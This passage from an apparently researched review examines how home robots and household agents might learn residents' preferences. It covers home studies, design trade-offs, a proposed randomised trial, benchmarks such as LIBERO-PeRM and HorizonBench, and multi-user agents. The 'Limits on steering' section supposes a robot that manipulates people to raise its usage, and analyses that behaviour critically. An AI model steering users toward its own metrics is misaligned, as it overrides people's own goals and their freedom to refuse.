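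Dennler and colleagues note that many of the behaviours people tried seemed unrelated to what they finally chose. Often people were just finding out what the robot could do. These choices were still useful because they showed which differences between behaviours people notice, even if they didn't show which behaviour a particular person prefers. Something similar might be possible in homes, where families experiment a lot in the first days. Their early play could help the robot learn that noise and distance matter, and later evidence could show how much.

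This is speculative, since participants in the first group spent only about 18 minutes on their designs and chose from menus. Dennler and colleagues warn that people who already know a robot may have little reason to explore, which could make the method less effective for robots they have used for some time.

### The study nobody here has run

The table compares the systems on the conditions that a full test of preference learning at home would have to meet.

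| System | Evidence it learned from | Setting | Time | Whose preferences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiwi | Mistakes and requests for help | Own home | 41 days on average | None; it learned each child's skill |
| Astro | Where and when people used it | Own home | At least a week per version | The household's, combined |
| Nest | Temperature changes and movement | Own home | Up to nine months | The household's, combined |
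| Silver and colleagues' feeding robot | Answers about meals | Online, plus one real meal | Five meals | One person's |
| Dennler and colleagues' Kuri | Exploration and rankings | Study sessions | Minutes | Each person's, using shared features |

Only the Nest thermostat learned for many months in shared homes. But it produced a temperature schedule, and because its maker did not publish the details of the algorithm, Yang and Newman could not check whether it estimated a reward function. It also could not tell household members apart.

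None of the studies examined here tested preference-based reward learning for months in a shared home. In such a study, a robot would estimate a reward function from the choices, corrections, demonstrations or remarks of several people who live together, and keep updating it without a researcher present. Researchers would then check whether the reward function still matched what each person wanted. None of the studies compared such a robot with one in the same kind of home whose settings people chose themselves.

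So the case against these methods is also untested. The Nest and the first version of Astro show that simple learners can mistake a guest's comfort or their own habits for a household's preferences. A robot that asked good questions and kept track of who answered might avoid both mistakes, or it might annoy people so much that they stopped answering.

Amazon has thousands of products in homes, but Lee and colleagues explain that its privacy rules limited what they could collect from customers, so they recruited coworkers instead. Even though these participants worked on the robot and the study lasted only about two weeks, the researchers lost more than half of their behavioural data.

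## How should a reward learner for the home be built and tested?

Nobody has yet tested such a learner for months in a shared home, so designers have to work from partial evidence. Home studies have found most of the problems a learner would face, but researchers have tested most of the remedies only in laboratories and simulations, if at all. The table separates the two kinds of evidence.

| Design choice | Evidence of the problem | Evidence for the remedy | Main cost |
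|---|---|---|---|
| Treat early estimates as provisional | Home studies | Laboratory, for a related method | Slower adaptation |
| Ask again later | Home studies | Laboratory (simulation) | Interruptions |
| Record who gave each answer | Home studies | Laboratory (simulation) | Data about individuals, and errors in recognising them |
| Let people inspect and edit preferences | Home studies | Home studies, but small ones | Effort, and less privacy within the household |
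| Ask for help when no known reward fits | Home studies | Mostly argument | Interruptions |
| Limit how the robot steers people | Mostly argument | Argument alone | Less help with goals people find hard |

A designer should first ask whether the robot needs to learn a given preference. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) makes this the first of its five recommendations for robots that adapt to individuals. It distinguishes customisation, where people choose the settings, from personalisation, where the robot infers what each person wants. Someone who never wants a robot in the bedroom can say so once. Learning is more useful for trade-offs that are hard to express as a setting, such as how much extra noise a cleaner floor is worth. It can also help people who lack the time or confidence to work through a menu.

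### Early estimates and later questions

A robot can keep its early estimates provisional by starting with a default that takes several answers to overturn. Suppose it begins as if it had already collected ten answers about its morning greeting, seven for a plain "good morning" and three for a joke. If someone picks the joke three times on the first day out of curiosity, jokes have 6 of 13 answers and the robot keeps the plain greeting. But someone who prefers jokes 80% of the time has to answer about seven questions before the robot changes, instead of one or two.

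The Nest thermostat, by contrast, was most responsive in its first few days. No home study has compared a cautious start with a highly responsive one. The closest support for starting cautiously is the 2020 finding that software infers preferences better when it models people as still discovering what they like.

A home robot needs to keep asking about preferences it has already learned, because they can change. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* proves that asking only when uncertain isn't enough. In its example, an assistant asks Kate which drink she likes and records Coke. The next day she is sleepy and wants tea, and the day after, she has switched to coffee. Both times the assistant already has an answer in memory, so it doesn't ask. If nobody corrects it, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to time. If people correct the first mistake after each change, it makes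 only one mistake per change.

When the assistant does detect that it is uncertain, a question with m equally likely answers cuts the chance of a mistake to at most 1/m, and k such questions cut it to at most 1/mᵏ. Suppose a robot brings someone a drink every morning for 180 days. Their taste changes twice, and on 36 other mornings the robot is unsure what to bring. If it asks one four-way question on each of those 36 mornings, it makes at most 36/4 + 2 = 11 mistakes. If it asks two, the limit falls to about four, so the extra 36 questions prevent up to seven mistakes. Few people would answer about five extra questions to avoid one wrong drink, but many might to avoid a mistake with their medication.

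The proof relies on people correcting the first mistake after a change, and the paper's tests used simulated users. The tired owner in the earlier example corrected the robot only 16% of the time, so the robot would make about six mistakes per change instead of one. A robot can partly make up for missing corrections by asking on a schedule or occasionally trying something different, and Andriella and colleagues recommend both. They add that surprises can be especially stressful for some people, including autistic children, so the robot should introduce changes gradually and, where appropriate, involve carers.

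People could also decide when the robot learns. In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, six disabled adults imagined a robot that would help them in restaurants. One suggested a "teaching mode" in which she could show it her preferences. Participants also wanted the robot to adapt during the meal and to check in with them only occasionally.

A teaching mode that people had to switch on would stop a robot from learning from play. But the robot would learn nothing from people who never used the mode, and would miss any change in their preferences after people stopped teaching. So far the idea is only something that participants said they wanted, without having used a robot.

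### Who answered, and who can see the answer?

Recording who answered helps only if the robot identifies people correctly. In the bedtime example, if the parent and child answer equally often and the robot attributes one answer in ten to the wrong person, 82% of the answers recorded for the parent favor 8 pm, instead of 90%. The robot still infers that the parent prefers 8 pm, but it underestimates the reward difference by about a third.

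If the parent answers nine times as often as the child, the same error rate does much more damage. Half of the answers in the child's record then come from the parent, and the child appears to have no preference between the two times. Recognition errors do the most harm to people who rarely answer, who are also the people separate records are mainly meant to help.

People could avoid most of these errors by answering on their own phones. The disabled diners suggested that the robot learn their voices, so it could tell them from others at the table. Both methods require storing more data about each person. To limit this data, the diners suggested that the robot learn what they needed, such as how small to cut their food, but not learn about their disabilities.

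Letting people read and change the robot's estimates could spare them many corrections. Home studies offer some direct support for this, since Nest owners rewrote their schedules and the two people who tried the feeding robot FEAST at home changed its behaviour by asking. But neither system showed people a reward function. A weight of 0.14 per centimetre would mean little to most owners, so the robot would have to translate it into something like "stay 40 centimetres from the laptop".

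Andriella and colleagues argue that people should be able to see what a robot has inferred as well as what it has recorded. For example, a robot might infer from someone's trips to the bathroom that they are ill. But in a shared home, a page listing preferences could show a parent what a child had said about the parent's rules. The robot's behaviour can also reveal private information, such as when it gives a medication reminder in front of a visitor. Andriella and colleagues leave open how to protect household members' privacy from one another. One option is to show personal preferences only to the person concerned and shared rules to everyone, but parents may reasonably want to see what a young child has told a robot.

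The reminder robot that Xu and colleagues placed with families had a privacy mode, which it entered by default after the day's last reminder. One father also used it during the day because he worked from home with sensitive client information. Parents in two families worried about young children undressing near the robot. A reward learner with a privacy mode would get less evidence about the hours when the mode was on, and would adapt more slowly to what people wanted then.

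### Asking for help

When people's behaviour fits no reward function the robot can represent, the robot could stop learning from that behaviour and ask what it has missed. Bobu and colleagues' laboratory method addresses the first by lowering the robot's confidence, but it doesn't have the robot ask a question.

Experience with faults suggests that people might welcome a robot that reports its problems. Hobbit's users accepted occasional failures if the robot reported them. The families with the reminder robot disliked helping it move around or reach its charging dock, but Xu and colleagues suggest that its silent failures may have been more frustrating, because nobody noticed them until much later. In one home, a closed door led the robot to overestimate the mess in a playroom, so it gave a girl a reminder when the room was already quite tidy. It could have said instead that it couldn't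 see the floor.

Too many questions would also be annoying. If a robot checks 20 habits a week and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will ask one needless question a week on average. With a 1% chance, it would ask one every five weeks, but it would take longer to notice when it really was missing something, such as the baby asleep at the other end of the flat. The robot also has to be able to use the answer. If it cannot represent a sleeping baby, it could at least offer to follow a simple rule, such as staying in the kitchen between one and three.

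### Limits on steering

If a robot is designed to maximise how often people use it, successful manipulation will count as good performance. Andriella and colleagues conclude that researchers have to judge the robot's influence against the person's own goals, because the robot's own measurements can't reveal the manipulation. They consider influence acceptable if it serves those goals, is transparent and leaves the person free to refuse. They would also restrict emotional appeals unless the user or another responsible person has explicitly allowed them.

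A designer could go further and leave frequency of use out of the reward function. The robot could also give less weight to choices that follow its own suggestions, and make no suggestions on randomly chosen days to see whether people still make the same choices. Nobody has tested these measures in homes, and they would slow the robot's learning. They could also make the robot less useful to someone who wants it to push them through rehabilitation exercises.

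Some conflicts between what people want and what is good for them would remain. Andriella and colleagues mention a person with diabetes who wants to eat many popsicles. More data about how much the person likes popsicles would not help resolve this conflict. They suggest that users, domain experts and ethicists decide together how the robot should respond in such cases.

### A six-month test

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend moving from simulations and laboratory tests to pilots in real settings, and then to long deployments, using common measures throughout. They suggest counting false alarms per resident per day and measuring carers' workload, recovery after faults and continued engagement. A reward learner needs further tests, because a robot could do well on all these measures and still be wrong about what people want.

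A suitable trial would randomly give half of the households a learning robot. The other half would get an identical robot with fixed default settings, which residents could change themselves. The researchers would then:

1. Question each member of the household separately in weeks 1, 4, 12 and 24, with children out of their parents' hearing.
2. Repeat some of the questions within two or three days to measure noise.
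3. Hold back some later answers and everyday choices, and have the learner predict them.
4. Log workarounds, such as blocking the robot's path, unplugging it or doing its job again by hand.
5. Keep questioning people who have stopped using the robot.

Each round would have 20 new questions and five repeats, and would take about 18 minutes at the pace of the participants with paralysis in Shankar and colleagues' study. Some households should answer only in week 24, in case repeated questioning changes what people want.

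The repeated questions show how well any learner could do. If people give the same answer the second time in a proportion a of cases, and all the questions are equally close calls, even a perfect model can predict only this share of their answers:

(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If people repeat 68% of their answers when asked again, a learner can predict at most 80% of them correctly. The limit is lower if some questions are closer calls than others. If a fixed default predicts 65% of the held-back answers and the learner predicts 74%, the learner has gained nine of the 15 points available, so it has done better than the 74% suggests.

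Comparing the learner with several simpler methods would show which parts of it are useful.

| Compare the learner with | If the learner does no better |
|---|---|
| The same default for every home | It has learned nothing useful about this household |
| Its own estimates from week 1 | Later learning added nothing |
| One estimate for the whole household | Telling people apart added nothing |
| A language model given the same history | The reward function added nothing |

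People may still have to work around a robot that predicts their preferences well, so the trial should also compare the two groups on workarounds and on how often residents, when asked at random moments, say the robot is doing what they want. If the share of favorable answers has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between homes, the trial needs about 36 households per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the 5% significance level. If a quarter of households drop out, it must start with 96 in total. At NEO's full price of $20,000, the robots alone would cost about $1.9 million, so it would make sense to run the first trial with robot vacuum cleaners.

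The fixed-default group would also help to measure the learning robot's influence on people. If people's answers change more in homes with a learning robot than in the fixed-default group, the learning may have caused the difference. But both groups would have a robot, so the trial could not show how much living with a robot changes people.

A survey in *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to study changes in preferences as they happen. In it, 160 people rated 52 everyday preferences, including ones about food and work, seven times over 13 weeks. They also named an event they had planned for the next two weeks, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated the same six again afterwards. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement could be noise, since people's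 ratings also vary without any event. Households in a robot trial could report expected visitors, births or new jobs, so that researchers could question them about their preferences before and after.

### What a 2026 benchmark leaves out

*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is an existing benchmark for personalised manipulation, with 312 simulated tasks for a robot arm, most of them paired with a preference. The 37 preferences include keeping away from part of a table, turning a mug's handle outwards and protecting the table's surface, which means putting the mug on a coaster.

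The benchmark scores task completion and preference satisfaction separately, which exposes failures that a single score would hide. The strongest of six models without preference training completed every task that specified how to perform an action, such as placing a mug, but scored only 25% on satisfaction. A version of this model trained on demonstrations scored 82% across all types of preference, but 28% when the same tasks and preferences appeared in new layouts. That would be a serious weakness in a home, where people move things every day.

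Preferences in the benchmark don't change. Each task states its preference in words, and the robot has no history with the user to learn from. Preferences can conflict, but the benchmark does not assign them to different people. When two preferences are incompatible, the score counts whichever one the robot satisfied better. A robot that gave the 8 pm reminder every night would therefore receive a full score, even though the child wanted 9 pm.

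The tests also don't cover whether the robot notices a conflict, weighs the preferences sensibly or asks for guidance. They do show that conflict can stop a robot from doing anything useful. When a preference was incompatible with the task, the robot completed the task in 33% of trials, followed the preference in 29% and did neither in the other 37.5%.

This makes the benchmark a good early step before a home trial. It can show whether a robot can act on a clearly stated preference. A robot needs to do that before it is worth testing whether it has learned the right preference.

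### Can a language model work it out from context?

Language models can now infer so much from context that all this may look unnecessary. Given the remark "the baby's finally down", a model can work out that vacuuming should wait, without needing a feature called "someone is asleep" or a parent who carries the robot to the kitchen on 12 afternoons.

This is a strong objection to hand-written lists of features, and some of the systems described earlier already use language models to edit such lists. The evidence on changing preferences is less encouraging. *HorizonBench* consists mainly of simulated conversations between users and assistants over six months. In one example, a user likes philosophical discussion in the form of questions, then becomes a chief executive and prefers direct advice, but never says so. The model must choose the most suitable of five replies, one of which fits the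 old preference. The best of 25 models was right 52.8% of the time.

On 200 of the questions about changed preferences, the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5%. Giving them only the relevant conversations did not improve their scores, so the length of the history was not the main problem. But adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. A robot could get such a sentence by asking people whether their preferences have changed.

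These results overstate how badly models handle change in particular. The researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history, which made the test harder. Across the 25 models, accuracy was only 2.7 points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones. Gemini 4 Argon's score suggests that better models will close some of the gap. However, *AlpsBench* (2026), which uses real conversations, also found that models had difficulty with preference drift and with information that users only implied.

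Better inference also can't replace missing evidence. If two people share a tablet and nobody records who tapped the answer, the model may be unable to infer who it was. Even a perfect model of both people's preferences wouldn't settle a disagreement between them.

Even *PARAssist*, a household assistance system built around a vision-language model, has a separate model of the user. The user model compares the tasks people do themselves with those they ask the robot to do, and retrains on recent days to follow changes. When a request is vague, the language model scores how well each possible task fits the situation, and the system multiplies that score by the user model's estimate of how likely the person is to want help with the task. A task that scores 0.9 for fit and 0.3 for preference gets 0.27, so it ranks below one that scores 0.6 and 0.8, which gets 0.48. The person then chooses from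 the suggestions.

Experiments indicated that the system's main parts contribute to its performance. But requests can be misleading evidence in homes, since someone who stops asking because the robot keeps failing would look like someone who prefers to do the task alone. The system also has to observe the person's activities and conversations, which many households may not accept.

A language model could therefore replace the list of features and perhaps the explicit reward function. It would still need dated answers, a record of who gave them and a reason to ask again. The comparison with a language model in the proposed trial would show how much the rest of the system adds.

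### Software agents that act for a household

Most of these lessons also apply to software that plans meals, books holidays or controls the heating. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* tested the same combination of questions and corrections in simulated object handling and in online shopping, and the conversations in *HorizonBench* involve no robot.

Shared software can also give some people too much influence. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that an agent with several users must track who is speaking and what it may reveal to whom, and needs an explicit rule for resolving conflicts. Without one, the agent may favour whoever writes most assertively or appears most often, much as pooled answers favoured the parent in the bedtime example.

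Each resident could instead have their own agent. An agent tied to one person's account would avoid many of the recognition errors that affect a shared robot, but the agents would then have to negotiate with each other. *MPAC* (2026) notes that common standards for connecting agents assume that one person or organisation is in charge of them all. That assumption fails when two residents' agents request different temperatures, because neither resident has authority over the other's agent. The paper proposes a protocol for coordinating such agents, but the family would still have to decide which outcomes are fair.

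A home robot has a stronger reason than software to ask before it acts, because its mistakes are often harder to reverse. *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025) describes a child and a neurodivergent person who want different lighting, and recommends controls that let people pause or undo what a system does. A lighting system can restore the old setting in a second, but a robot that wakes a baby or breaks a plate cannot undo it.

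A moving robot also creates privacy problems that a phone chatbot does not, because visitors may not be able to tell where it will go or what it will record. A robot may also be more persuasive. Andriella and colleagues cite a review of 65 studies in which people perceived agents with a physical body more favorably than virtual versions. Studies of trust are more mixed, and some found no difference between a robot and a virtual character or smart speaker. Limits on steering users therefore make sense for software too, although the case may be stronger for robots.

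The evidence from rearranged furniture, door sills and noise depends on the robot being physically in the room. People can work around software too, but they may leave fewer traces. A household robot might see someone sweeping up after it, but if a family dislikes the hotels a software agent suggests, they can book one on another website and the agent may never find out.
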